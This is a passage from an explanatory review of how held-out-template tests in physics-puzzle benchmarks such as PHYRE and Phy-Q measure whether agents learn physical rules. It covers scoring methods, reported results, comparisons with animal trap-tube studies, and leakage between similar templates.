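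A held-out-template test would be harder to set up in KinDER than in PHYRE or Phy-Q. Each robot action has five numbers in KinDER's two-dimensional environments and eleven in its three-dimensional ones, so an agent trained in one kind can't act in the other without modification. In PHYRE, all templates in a tier take the same kind of action, so an agent can attempt a new template from that tier unmodified.

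In *IMBench*, by Maurya, Jain and colleagues (2026), a simulated robot arm must do 35 tasks, such as sliding a thin plate over the edge of a table to grip it. All but two of the tasks fall into seven categories, each involving one kind of physical insight. These categories resemble Phy-Q's scenarios, and one could hold out some tasks from each. Maurya and colleagues instead trained agents on demonstrations of the tasks and tested them on the same tasks, with 20 random seeds. They also tested two pretrained models without training them on any of the tasks, which in effect holds out all of them, and these models almost never succeeded.

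For eight of the tasks, they ran a further test in which they changed the main physical factor. In one balancing task, for example, they moved the object's centre of mass, and the success rate of a pretrained model that had practised the task fell from 71% to 12%. The same model's success rate fell less at toppling a chain of dominoes, from 73% to 52%, and rose from 28% to 40% at grasping a swinging ball. The success rate of an agent trained from scratch fell from 35% to zero on the swinging ball.

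Holding out a template changes the layout but keeps the physics, so it catches agents that depend on the layout. Moving an object's centre of mass changes the physics within the same layout, which catches agents that repeat the usual movement without allowing for where the weight is. An agent could pass either test and fail the other. For example, it might learn to adjust to a shifted weight in one familiar scene without recognizing that the same adjustment is useful elsewhere.

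### What each split can test

| What is new in the test | Where researchers use it | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from familiar templates | PHYRE and Phy-Q (within-template), KinDER, IMBench | Whether an agent copes with small changes to a known design | Whether it would cope with a different design |
| Templates from a familiar scenario | Phy-Q | Whether an agent can apply what it learned about one strategy to other layouts | Whether it can choose the right strategy from several |
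| Templates from anywhere in the tier | PHYRE (cross-template) | Whether an agent's knowledge is general enough for a varied set of puzzles | Whether an agent that fails had a chance to learn the strategy it needed |
| Combinations of familiar ideas | I-PHYRE | Whether an agent can join ideas it learned separately | Whether a failure comes from poor physics or from difficulty with longer plans |
| A physical property in a familiar scene | IMBench | Whether an agent adjusts its actions to that property | Whether it recognizes the same physics in another layout |
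| A whole scenario | Possible in Phy-Q and Physion | Whether general knowledge of motion is enough to deal with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle | Whether an agent can carry over a strategy it has practised |

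## What success or failure on unseen templates can show

A held-out-template test gives researchers a pass rate, but they want to know whether the agent learned the rule. Xue and colleagues connect the two with an explicit assumption: an agent that has learned a scenario's rule from some of its templates should be able to apply it to the others. For the bouncing scenario, this leads to the following argument about an agent that does badly:

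1. If an agent has learned the bouncing rule, it will solve tasks from unseen bouncing templates.
2. This agent does not solve tasks from unseen bouncing templates.
3. Therefore, this agent has not learned the bouncing rule.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. We can test the second premise by measuring the agent's performance, but interpreting the result takes some judgement, because an agent that passes 20% of the tasks has neither solved the templates nor completely failed on them. The first premise is the weak one, because it links what an agent has learned to what it does, and an agent can learn the rule and still fail.

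### Failing with the right rule

Suppose an agent trains on templates 6.1 to 6.3 and really does learn to look for a surface from which a rebound could reach the pig. It could still fail on the test templates for several reasons:

- The agent misperceives an object. Template 6.5 contains a big pig, and an agent that learned to recognize only smaller ones may take it for a block.
- The agent lacks precision. It picks the right surface but releases the bird at slightly the wrong angle, so the rebound misses.
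- The agent doesn't see that the rule applies. The pig in template 6.4 sits on a flat surface, rather than on a slope or in a pouch, and the agent may not connect this layout with the puzzles it practised.

In each case the agent has learned the rule but doesn't solve the tasks, so the first premise is false. Researchers can repair it by saying that an agent that has learned the rule will solve the tasks if it also recognizes the objects, sees that the rule applies and aims well enough. But then a failure shows only that the agent lacks the rule or at least one of these other abilities.

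Cognitive scientists call the underlying knowledge *competence* and behaviour on a particular occasion *performance*, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate how performance can misrepresent competence with one student who cheats on a test and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They point out that psychologists who study people watch for both kinds of error, while researchers who study language models almost always watch only for undeserved success.

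Xue and colleagues also distrust high scores within a template, but they take low scores on unseen templates as a sign that agents struggle to learn the underlying rules. That conclusion is safer because they took care to ensure coverage and to require little dexterity.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, offers a principle for judging whether such precautions are enough. When a system fails at a task that a capacity should have let it do, we can infer that it lacks the capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with its having it. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

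Misperception probably isn't the main reason Phy-Q's learning agents did much worse on unseen templates, because the drop occurred both in agents that Xue and colleagues trained on screenshots and in agents they trained on a map that labels the type of each object. An agent that has trained on only one scenario is also unlikely to overlook the rule, though it may still choose the wrong surface.

Poor aim is a more serious possibility, because the learning agents have to find the release angle themselves. An agent that has never had to aim at a certain spot might know that it should hit the surface there but not know which angle will get the bird to it. A good within-template score doesn't rule this out, since the surfaces hardly move between tasks from the same template. Researchers could check by having the agent choose only which object to hit and leaving the angle to the trajectory planner.

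Researchers can sometimes look at competence more directly. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a benchmark built around simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to write down the rule they had found.

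OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text, slightly more than the 73% that people solved from pictures. When o3 received pictures, as people did, and had no programming tools, it solved only 6%. But a substantial share of the rules that the models wrote for the pictures were the ones the puzzle designers had in mind, so the models had often worked out what to do and then failed to produce the right grid. Judged by the 6% alone, o3 would seem to lack the concepts almost entirely. Phy-Q's learning agents can't write down their rules, so researchers have little besides the pass rate to judge them by.

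### How much a pass is worth

Passing unseen templates supports the claim that an agent learned the rule only to the extent that no heuristic would also have passed. Xue and colleagues tested a program called Pig Shooter, which picks a pig at random and fires straight at it. It does exceptionally well on the test templates for single force and multiple forces because they require only a direct hit, so Xue and colleagues leave those two scenarios out of their overall score.

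How strongly a pass suggests that an agent learned the rule depends on how likely a heuristic is to pass. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 agents have trained on bouncing, and half learned the rule while half learned a heuristic. If a rule-learner passes the test with probability 0.8 and a heuristic-learner with probability 0.1, then on average 40 rule-learners and 5 heuristic-learners pass. The probability that an agent has the rule is 0.5 before the test and 40/45, or 0.89, if it passes.

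Now suppose the test templates are so similar to the training templates that a heuristic-learner passes with probability 0.6. (Phy-Q's templates 6.2 and 6.5, for example, have almost the same description apart from the size of the pig.) This time 30 heuristic-learners pass along with the 40 rule-learners. The probability that a passing agent has the rule drops to 40/70, or 0.57, barely higher than before the test.

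The same arithmetic works for failures. In the original test, 10 rule-learners and 45 heuristic-learners fail, so the probability that a failing agent has learned the rule is 10/55, or 0.18. If trouble recognizing the objects lowers a rule-learner's chance of passing to 0.3, 35 rule-learners fail along with the 45 heuristic-learners, and the probability that a failing agent has learned the rule rises to 35/80, or 0.44.

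| Test | Rule-learner passes | Heuristic-learner passes | Probability of the rule after a pass | Probability of the rule after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layouts, familiar objects | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Layouts similar to training | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| New layouts, objects hard to recognize | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Layouts similar to those in training mainly weaken the evidence from a pass, while perception problems mainly weaken the evidence from a failure. An agent that passes even though the objects are hard to recognize probably still has the rule, because agents that learned only a heuristic rarely pass. A benchmark can therefore provide good evidence when agents pass and poor evidence when they fail, or the reverse.

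How much a pass shows also depends on the starting probability that an agent learned the rule. Geirhos and colleagues give good reasons to expect shortcuts whenever the training data allow them, so 0.5 may be too high. If only 10 of the 100 agents had learned the rule, 8 of them would pass the original test, along with 9 of the 90 agents that learned a heuristic. The probability that a passing agent had learned the rule would then be 8/17, or about 0.47.

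Nobody knows the real values for PHYRE or Phy-Q, but Phy-Q's human players give some idea of how often someone who understands the physics passes. They averaged 1.86 attempts per task with a limit of five, so they can't have solved more than about 79% of the tasks on the first attempt. Expecting an agent with the rule to pass nearly every task on its single attempt therefore holds it to a higher standard than people meet.

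The illustration also simplifies by including only two kinds of agent. A real agent may learn something in between, such as a rule that covers flat surfaces but not inclined ones, and its pass rate will then depend heavily on which templates are in the test.

### Apes and the trap tube

Animal psychologists had the same difficulties with a puzzle called the trap tube. Food lies inside a clear tube, next to a hole with a trap below it. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and loses it if it falls into the trap. When Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this puzzle to four capuchin monkeys in 1994, only one had solved it after 120 trials.

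The successful monkey might have understood that food falls into holes, or it might have learned only to insert the stick at the end farther from the food, which also worked because the trap was in the middle of the tube. Visalberghi and Limongelli tried to distinguish these explanations by turning the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and couldn't catch anything. The monkey kept pushing the food away from the trap, and they concluded that it had learned a procedure without understanding the trap. Povinelli later got a similar result with a chimpanzee, Megan, who inserted the stick at the far end in 39 of 40 trials with a harmless trap.

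Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, describe an objection to this reasoning. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so one that avoids it may still understand how traps work.

Experiments on people support this. Psychologists gave ten undergraduates a trap tube with chocolates in it, and all of them avoided the working traps whenever they could. When the traps were upside down and the chocolate lay closer to one end, the students inserted the stick at the end farther from the chocolate in 36 of 40 trials, almost as consistently as Megan. They seem to have been pushing the chocolate out the shorter way, since they did the same in tubes without traps and showed no preference when the chocolate was in the middle.

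A second experiment used drawings of a table with two rakes, either of which would bring in the food. On one side the table had a hole, placed where the food wouldn't pass over it. Of 19 students, 15 chose the side without the hole in one version and 16 in another, and most explained that this made them less likely to lose the food. They avoided the harmless hole because they knew what holes do. (Martin-Ordas and colleagues mention this research but report the result the wrong way round.)

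Turning the trap upside down was a poor test because an animal that understands traps and one that follows a habit can behave the same way. Moving the trap away from the middle is a better test because following the old habit then sometimes pushes the food into the trap. Visalberghi and Limongelli's monkey solved only 20% of those trials. Similarly, an unseen template should make the suspected heuristic fail, not just make it unnecessary.

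The better test still has the limits of any test based on failure. The monkey's mistakes show that it was following its habit, but it may still have known something about holes.

Martin-Ordas and colleagues came closest to a held-out-template test. They gave 20 great apes of four species two puzzles that should be solvable with the same knowledge. One was a trap tube, and the other was a flat platform with a gap on one side, where the ape also had to use a stick to move food away from the gap. Each ape had 36 trials with each puzzle, except one gorilla that stopped early. Their study is almost certainly the primate study that Bakhtin and colleagues cite.

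Of the 20 apes, 12 solved the platform puzzle, meaning that they did better than chance, 8 solved the tube puzzle, and 5 solved both. If success on one puzzle were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect 20 × 12/20 × 8/20 = 4.8 apes to solve both, which is close to the 5 that did. The correlation between the apes' scores on the two puzzles was 0.13, although Martin-Ordas and colleagues had expected a clear positive correlation.

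They suggest three possible explanations. The apes may have learned which actions work in each puzzle without understanding either. They may have had some understanding of traps that they could express only through certain actions. For example, in an earlier study, apes that had solved a trap tube when they could either rake or push the food failed when they could only push it. Or they may have understood each puzzle separately without noticing that the two were alike. Only the first is a heuristic in the sense that matters for Phy-Q. In the other two, the animal knows something relevant that its score doesn't reflect. The lack of transfer is equally compatible with all three.

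The lack of transfer is uncertain because, with 20 animals, the correlation that Martin-Ordas and colleagues measured is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.5. Martin-Ordas and Call then compared four trap puzzles in *Assessing generalization within and between trap tasks in the great apes* (2009) and found positive correlations between some of them. They concluded that apes know something about what traps do, but that this knowledge is fragile and may not be abstract enough for broad analogies.

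Other experiments show that the demands of a puzzle can hide what an animal knows. Girndt, Meier and Call tested 37 apes on the trap-table task (*Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*). The apes avoided the trap when they could put the tool in place themselves, but not when the experimenters had already laid it on the table. Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) found that chimpanzees did much better on the trap problem when they didn't have to use a tool (*Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool Use Is Removed*).

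Psychologists at first interpreted many of these failures as a lack of causal knowledge, but some of the failures disappeared when they changed the tool or its position and left the trap as it was. A low score on unseen templates may likewise come from the way the agent sees the scene or takes its shots, so it is doubtful evidence that the agent failed to learn the rule until someone has varied both. Testing people on the same puzzles also helps because it can expose a bad test, as it did with the harmless trap. But it can't show that an agent sees and aims well enough, especially if the people had help with aiming, as they did in Phy-Q.

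### More than one rule always fits

Passing more tests makes a heuristic less likely, but no finite number of tests can single out one rule, because some other rule will always agree with the intended one on every task so far and differ on the next. Suppose an agent passes every task from all six bouncing templates. It may have learned to find a surface that sends the bird to the pig. It may instead do this only for surfaces in the right half of the screen, if the designers happened to put them all there. Or it may have a separate procedure for each of the six layouts.

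Beger and colleagues found cases where a model reached the right answer using an unintended rule. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted every demonstration and happened to give the right answer.

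In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, then by colour code, and removed the first two. This rule also fitted every demonstration, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Each model had learned a rule the designers didn't intend, and whether it passed depended on the test grid.

Using more test grids makes such luck less likely. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind, with ten test grids each. The best model they tested answered 63% of the grids correctly, but every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. With a single test grid per puzzle, the best model would have appeared to solve well over half of the puzzles. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, so some of the misses are probably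 slips in applying the right rule, and the stricter score may underestimate what the models know.

Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, argue that no number of extra tests will allow strong inferences about chimpanzees. They hung an untied rope around a peg on a sliding block that carried food. Pulling one end drew the rope off the peg, so the chimpanzee had to pull both ends together. Five of seven chimpanzees had learned this by the fourth trial.

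Povinelli and Henley deny that this shows any grasp of force, because a chimpanzee only needs to notice that the block stays put when it pulls one length of rope and moves when it pulls two. They say even perfect performance from the first trial wouldn't have changed their view. A transfer test has to be similar enough to an animal's past experience to make sense to it, yet different enough that past experience can't provide the answer, and they see no principled way to decide how similar the test should be.

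Anyone who writes held-out templates faces the same problem. Template 6.4 has to be similar enough to template 6.1 for one rule to solve both, but different enough that a single habit can't. Povinelli and Henley's argument is a weaker objection here because they are asking whether chimpanzees have an abstract concept of force, while a physical rule in Phy-Q is only a strategy. An agent that could find the right surface in any new layout by tracking visible shapes and paths would have learned the bouncing rule, whether or not it had a concept of force.

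Researchers can rule out particular heuristics, ideally by naming them before the test. If they suspect that an agent always releases at about 40 degrees, or always aims at the tallest block, they can write that habit as a short program and run it on the test templates. The program's pass rate directly estimates the number that accounted for the difference between 0.89 and 0.57 in the illustration. If the program does badly and the agent does well, the agent isn't relying on that habit, although it may be relying on another.

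An extra template is most useful if a heuristic that worked on all the earlier ones fails on it. For example, if an agent only ever looks for the surface in the right half of the screen, one template with the surface on the left might be enough to reveal this, whereas ten more with it on the right would not.

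## What agents trained on the puzzles have scored

Learning agents did worse on unseen templates than on familiar ones, but the size of the gap is hard to determine because PHYRE and Phy-Q score agents differently and Phy-Q's two averages cover different sets of templates. The results also date from about 2019 to 2022, so they describe an earlier generation of agents.

### AUCCESS

AUCCESS, PHYRE's score, rewards agents that need few of their 100 attempts at each task. Let *s*ₖ be the percentage of test tasks that an agent has solved within *k* attempts. Then

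AUCCESS = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ = log(*k* + 1) − log(*k*) and *k* runs from 1 to 100.

The weights fall quickly, from 0.69 for the first attempt to 0.10 for the tenth and 0.01 for the hundredth.

The formula is easier to follow for a single task. If the agent solves it on attempt *m*, the task counts as solved at every *k* from *m* to 100. Most of the logarithms cancel when we add up those weights, which leaves log 101 − log *m* out of a total of log 101. The task therefore contributes 1 − log *m* / log 101:

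| Attempt that solves the task | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| Never | 0 |

AUCCESS is the average contribution over all test tasks, times 100. An agent that solves one of three tasks on its first attempt, another on its tenth, and never solves the third would score 50.

Very different agents can get the same AUCCESS score. A score of 36.8 could come from an agent that solves every task on about the 18th attempt, or from one that solves 37% of the tasks on the first attempt and never solves the rest. The percentage of tasks solved within ten attempts, which Bakhtin and colleagues also report, helps tell such agents apart.

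### The Phy-Q score

Xue and colleagues report plain pass rates, but they also combine the held-out-template results into a Phy-Q score, which they modelled on human IQ. It leaves out the single-force and multiple-forces scenarios, where a direct hit is enough. For each of the other 13 scenarios, they take the agent's pass rate, subtract the average human pass rate, and divide by the standard deviation of the human pass rates. The average of these 13 numbers is *Z*, and

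Phy-Q score = 100 + 100 × *Z* / |*Z*(random)|,

where *Z*(random) is the value for an agent that shoots at random. An agent that matches the average human in every scenario has *Z* = 0 and scores 100, while the random agent scores 0. Xue and colleagues give the scaling factor, 100 / |*Z*(random)|, as 13.58, so the random agent was on average about 7.4 human standard deviations below the human mean.

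Since the score averages over 13 scenarios, an improvement of one human standard deviation in a single scenario adds about one point. The same gain in pass rate therefore adds more to the score in scenarios where human results varied less. A gain of 10 percentage points adds about two points if the human standard deviation is 5 percentage points, but only half a point if it is 20.

### The first results on PHYRE

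Bakhtin and colleagues' main learning agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a picture of the scene and a proposed ball placement and predicts whether the placement will solve the task. They trained it on the simulated outcomes of 100,000 random placements per training task. For each test task, the network rated a fixed list of 10,000 placements, and the agent tried them from highest rated to lowest.

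They compared the DQN with an agent that places balls at random and with the simple agent that memorizes a ranked list of placements. On unseen templates, the memorizing agent uses the same list for every task and ignores the picture. These are the mean AUCCESS scores:

| Agent | One ball, familiar templates | One ball, unseen templates | Two balls, familiar templates | Two balls, unseen templates |
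|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Memorized list | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |

With one ball, the DQN solved 81% of the tasks from familiar templates within ten attempts, but only 35% of those from unseen templates. With two balls, the figures were 75% and 22%. (The table leaves out versions of the agents that went on learning during the test.)

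According to Xu and colleagues, both tests use 1,600 tasks for training, 400 for validation and 500 for testing, so each cross-template fold holds out five templates. The random agent also scores nearly the same on both, at least with one ball, which means the unseen templates were on average about as easy to solve by luck. The DQN's 41-point drop therefore can't come from test tasks that were harder to solve by luck.

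The memorized list doesn't depend on the scene, but it scored 18.5 on unseen one-ball templates, compared with 13.0 for the random agent. Some placements tend to work across PHYRE templates, so an agent can get part of its cross-template score without learning any physics. This makes 18.5 a fairer baseline than 13.0 for the DQN's 36.8.

The list's score of 2.4 on familiar templates is strangely low, because the agent had a separate ranking for each of those templates, and placements that solved many of a template's training tasks should do at least as well as random ones on its other tasks. Bakhtin and colleagues write that familiar templates were much easier for all the non-random agents, but their figures for this agent contradict that. They don't explain the result, and an error in the evaluation seems possible.

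### Later methods on PHYRE

Bakhtin and colleagues suggested that agents should learn to predict how a scene will unfold. Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning*. Their best agent predicted ten seconds of motion, one frame per second, and used the prediction to judge whether a placement would work. On familiar templates, this raised AUCCESS from 76.7 to 80.0 and helped most in scenes with many objects. On unseen templates, the agent scored 40.7 without prediction and 40.3 with it.

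Girdhar and colleagues suggest that the predicted motion on unseen templates was realistic but not accurate enough. A slightly different placement can turn a success into a failure, so a small prediction error can lead the agent to the wrong choice. The researchers also chose the agents' settings based on performance on familiar templates, which may have favoured methods that do well on those templates.

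*Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that uses each object's surroundings and its interactions with other objects to predict its path. The network scored 85.2 on familiar templates and 42.2 on unseen ones.

The next table compares these methods on one-ball puzzles, with scores averaged over ten folds. The last column shows the share of an agent's advantage over random placement that remains on unseen templates. For the DQN, this is (36.8 − 13.0) / (77.6 − 13.7), or 37%.

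| Method | Familiar templates | Unseen templates | Gap | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Bakhtin and colleagues | 77.6 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 37% |
| No prediction, Girdhar and colleagues | 76.7 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 44% |
| With prediction, Girdhar and colleagues | 80.0 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 41% |
| Object paths, Qi and colleagues | 85.2 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 41% |

The gap is about two points larger for Qi and colleagues' network than for the DQN, though a slightly larger share of the network's advantage carries over to unseen templates. Neither difference means much, because scores on those templates vary widely from fold to fold.

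Two-ball puzzles received less attention. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) lists nine later approaches to PHYRE, and only one, by Ahmed and colleagues (2021), included the two-ball tier. It scored 77 on familiar templates and 24 on unseen ones. Those scores are about nine points and one point higher than the DQN's, so the gap between familiar and unseen templates clearly widened on this tier.

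In *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier pretrained on other pictures and trained it further to predict whether a placement would succeed. It didn't predict any motion, yet it scored 84.2 on familiar one-ball templates and 56.3 on unseen ones. That gap of only 28 points seems to break the pattern.

This probably overstates the improvement. Li and colleagues compare their classifier with the two earlier methods, and their figures for those methods on familiar templates nearly match the original papers. For unseen templates, they list 50.9 for Qi and colleagues' network and 52.6 for Girdhar and colleagues' agent, but the original averages over the ten folds were 42.2 and 40.3. Li and colleagues don't state which folds they used. Easier folds would explain the difference, since even the original DQN scored 43.7 on the first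 fold.

If the comparison with Qi and colleagues' network is fair, the classifier was about 5 points better on unseen templates. Adding this to the ten-fold average of 42.2 gives a score of roughly 48 and a gap of about 36 points. That would be a modest improvement.

It is also unclear what the classifier learned. Li and colleagues suggest that it picked up general knowledge that carries over to new puzzles, for example that the ball should usually go near the moving objects. This would help in many layouts, but it is closer to a heuristic than to a rule for solving any of them.

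### Where the PHYRE agents go wrong

Another experiment by Li and colleagues helps locate the problem. They trained a video classifier to judge whether a placement would work from frames of the real simulator, taken one second apart. With eight frames, it scored about 95 on both familiar and unseen templates. Eight frames showed most of what happened, so the classifier mainly had to recognize success, and that ability carried over almost perfectly to new layouts.

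They then replaced the real frames with predicted ones:

| What the classifier saw | Familiar templates | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| The starting picture only | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| The starting picture and three predicted frames | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| Four real frames | 86.8 | 73.8 |

The predicted frames made almost no difference, even with the better of the two training methods tested. The other method was to train the predictor on motion alone before training the classifier. With that method, the predictor's error was seven times as large on unseen templates as on familiar ones.

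This is evidence that the agents failed to learn how PHYRE's objects move, since a predictor that had learned the shared physics should not get so much worse when the objects are rearranged. It is weaker evidence about strategies such as knocking over a jar, which some of the training sets may never have required.

By 2025, some researchers were using the puzzles in other ways. Xu and colleagues tested pretrained models on them without further training. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes Interphyre, a related environment for comparing a model's internal activity with simulated physical outcomes.

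### Pass rates on Phy-Q

Xue and colleagues report results for four learning agents. Two were DQNs, and two had an extra module designed to detect relations between objects. One agent of each kind saw screenshots, and the other received a symbolic map of the objects.

On familiar templates, the two agents with symbolic input passed about 33% of the tasks on average, and the two with screenshots about 24%. On held-out templates, the symbolic DQN passed 12% and the screenshot DQN 10%. The relational agents passed 14% with symbolic input and 9% with screenshots, so the relational module, which was meant to help with new layouts, made little difference.

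Even the better agents failed two thirds of the tasks from a template they had practised, probably in part because they had so little practice. In each round of training, ten copies of the agent each played a randomly chosen task ten times. The within-template test allowed at most 16 rounds, or 1,600 plays. The 80 training tasks and 180 release angles allow 14,400 different first shots, so an agent could have tried at most a ninth of them. By comparison, PHYRE's DQN had 100,000 placements to learn from for each task.

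This matters for the conclusion that Phy-Q's agents memorize special-purpose heuristics, because an agent that fails most tasks from a familiar template may not have learned even a good heuristic. Such an agent can be expected to fail on held-out templates too, and that failure is weak evidence about whether a better-trained agent would learn the rule. PHYRE's DQN provides clearer evidence because it did well on familiar templates before failing on unseen ones.

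### The hand-written agents

Xue and colleagues also tested four programs from an annual Angry Birds competition for AI. Three of them, Bambirds, Eagle's Wing and Datalab, had each won the competition twice. Their developers wrote the strategies by hand, without seeing Phy-Q's tasks. Bambirds, for example, chooses among nine strategies, such as starting a domino effect or hitting a block that supports a heavy object. The fourth program was Pig Shooter, which only fires at pigs.

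On templates the learning agents had trained on, the three champions, which don't train, passed 14% to 15% of the tasks, about half as many as the learning agents. On the held-out templates, the champions passed almost twice as many tasks as the learning agents.

The programs with built-in strategies generally did best in scenarios that matched those strategies. Bambirds led in the falling and clearing-paths scenarios. It analyses the positions of blocks and pigs relative to each other, and it was the only program with a strategy for targeting blocks that protect a pig. Xue and colleagues conclude that strategic rules written by people generalize very well.

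Much of the champions' success came from the single-force and multiple-forces scenarios, where shooting at a pig is enough. Without those two, Eagle's Wing passed 11.4% of the held-out tasks and Bambirds 10.2%, so the hand-written strategies failed on most of the puzzles that need more than a direct hit. The learning agents' overall rates of 9% to 14% still include the two easy scenarios, so these figures don't establish which kind of agent was better on the rest.

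### Harder templates or failed transfer

Phy-Q's within-template average covers all 75 templates, while its held-out average covers only the 34 test templates. If those 34 are harder than the rest, the held-out average will be lower even for an agent that perfectly transfers what it learned.

In an invented example, an agent trained and tested within each template passes 45% of the tasks from the 41 training templates and 18.5% of those from the 34 test templates. Its average over all 75 is 33%, the same as the real symbolic agents. When the test templates are held out of training, it passes 14% of their tasks, which looks like a loss of 19 percentage points. Holding out the templates accounts for only 4.5 of those points, the drop from 18.5% to 14%. The other 14.5 come from comparing different puzzles, since the 33% average also includes the training templates.

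The hand-written agents provide a partial check on whether the held-out templates were harder. These agents don't train, so their pass rates can differ between the two tests only because the tasks differ. The learning agents averaged about 11% on the 34 held-out templates, and the champions passed "almost twice as many", or around 20%. The champions' pass rate on all 75 templates was 14–15%, so the held-out templates were easier for them. Greater difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the learning agents' drop.

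The check is only partial because the same two easy scenarios affect it. In the single-force scenario, only one of the bird's two flight paths works in two of the three training templates, and the third requires a specific stretch of the slingshot. Either flight path works in both test templates. The multiple-forces scenario has the same design. This makes the test templates easier for a program that aims straight at pigs, and may account for much of the champions' improvement. The check is also limited because a puzzle that is easy for a hand-written program may be hard for a network to learn, or the reverse.

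A better method is to test an agent twice on the same template, such as 6.4, once after training on other tasks from 6.4 and once after training only on 6.1 to 6.3. The template's difficulty would then be the same in both scores. *Solving Physics Puzzles by Reasoning about Paths* (2020) uses this design for PHYRE and reports both scores for each of the 25 one-ball templates. Xue and colleagues plot within-template pass rates for all 75 Phy-Q templates, so one could at least average them over the 34 test templates and compare the average with the held-out result.

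### Changing ranks and the human baseline

The ranking of the agents on held-out templates depends on whether they are compared by pass rate or by Phy-Q score. Eagle's Wing had a higher pass rate than Bambirds, even without the two easy scenarios, but Bambirds had the higher Phy-Q score, 14 to 12. Datalab scored 7, behind the screenshot DQN and the symbolic relational agent, although both had lower overall pass rates. Pig Shooter scored −2, slightly worse than shooting at random.

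Part of this comes from dropping the easy scenarios, and the rest comes from the weighting. Scenarios where human pass rates vary little count for more in the score, so Bambirds must have gained more in those. But how much people differ in a scenario has no obvious connection to how well it tests an agent's grasp of physics. The pass rates for each scenario are more useful than either overall ranking for judging whether agents learned a rule.

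Xue and colleagues point out that the Phy-Q score ranks the four hand-written agents in the same order as their results on levels from the 2021 competition. This is weak support for the score, because the comparison covers only four agents with 40 plays each, and two of them, Eagle's Wing and Datalab, passed those levels equally often and differed only in points.

Phy-Q's human baseline of 100 shows that people can solve the puzzles. It doesn't measure how well they transfer a rule from the training templates to the test templates, because the volunteers never trained on some templates and then faced others.

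The scoring also favours the volunteers. Passing on the first of their five attempts counted as a pass rate of 100%, and passing on the fifth as 20%. If a pass on attempt *m* counts as 1/*m*, which fits both figures, a person with an even chance of passing on every attempt would average 69%. A learning agent with the same even chance would average 50%, because it plays each task once. This makes the gap between 14 and 100 look somewhat larger than it is, but people were too far ahead for the scoring to explain all of it.

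## Leakage between related templates

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test templates reaches an agent or its designers and raises the agent's score without the agent learning the rule. Agents score badly on unseen templates, and leakage may have raised even these low scores. Because leakage only raises scores, it can't explain why agents failed on PHYRE and Phy-Q. It will matter more once an agent passes, since it could then be the reason the agent passed.

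### Near-duplicate templates

A test template may be so similar to a training template that it is hardly new. Xue and colleagues don't report checking their split for such pairs, but they briefly describe the solution to almost every template. Comparing the descriptions turns up several candidates:

| Training and test template | What both require | What differs in the test template |
|---|---|---|
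| 3.3 and 3.6 | Rolling a circular object down a ramp into the pig | The pig is out of direct reach, where before something blocked the path to it |
| 4.1 and 4.5 | Dropping a square block onto the pig | The player no longer has to choose the correct path |
| 4.2 and 4.4 | Dropping a circular block onto the pig | The player no longer has to choose the correct path |
| 5.1 and 5.4 | Sliding a block into a pig that the bird can't reach | The block slides on the ground, where before it slid on a flat surface |
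| 5.3 and 5.5 | Sliding a block into a pig whose path is blocked | The block slides on the ground, where before it slid on a flat surface |
| 6.2 and 6.5 | Bouncing the bird upwards off a lower surface | The pig is big |
| 7.3 and 7.4 | Rolling the smaller, lighter ball to the pig | The ball rolls only on a flat surface, without a slope |
| 13.2 and 13.4 | Knocking whatever blocks the path into a slit | There is one block to clear, where before there were several |

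Eight of the 30 test templates that count towards the Phy-Q score closely resemble a training template. Four of the eight (4.4, 4.5, 7.4 and 13.4) differ from the training template mainly by leaving something out, and may be easier than the puzzle the agent practised.

Similar descriptions don't prove leakage, because all templates in a scenario are supposed to share a rule and the descriptions leave out most positions and distances. Templates 6.2 and 6.5, for example, might need release angles 20 degrees apart, and an agent that had memorized the angle for one would then fail on the other. The template drawings show the layouts roughly, and Xue and colleagues released the task files, so anyone can compare the exact positions.

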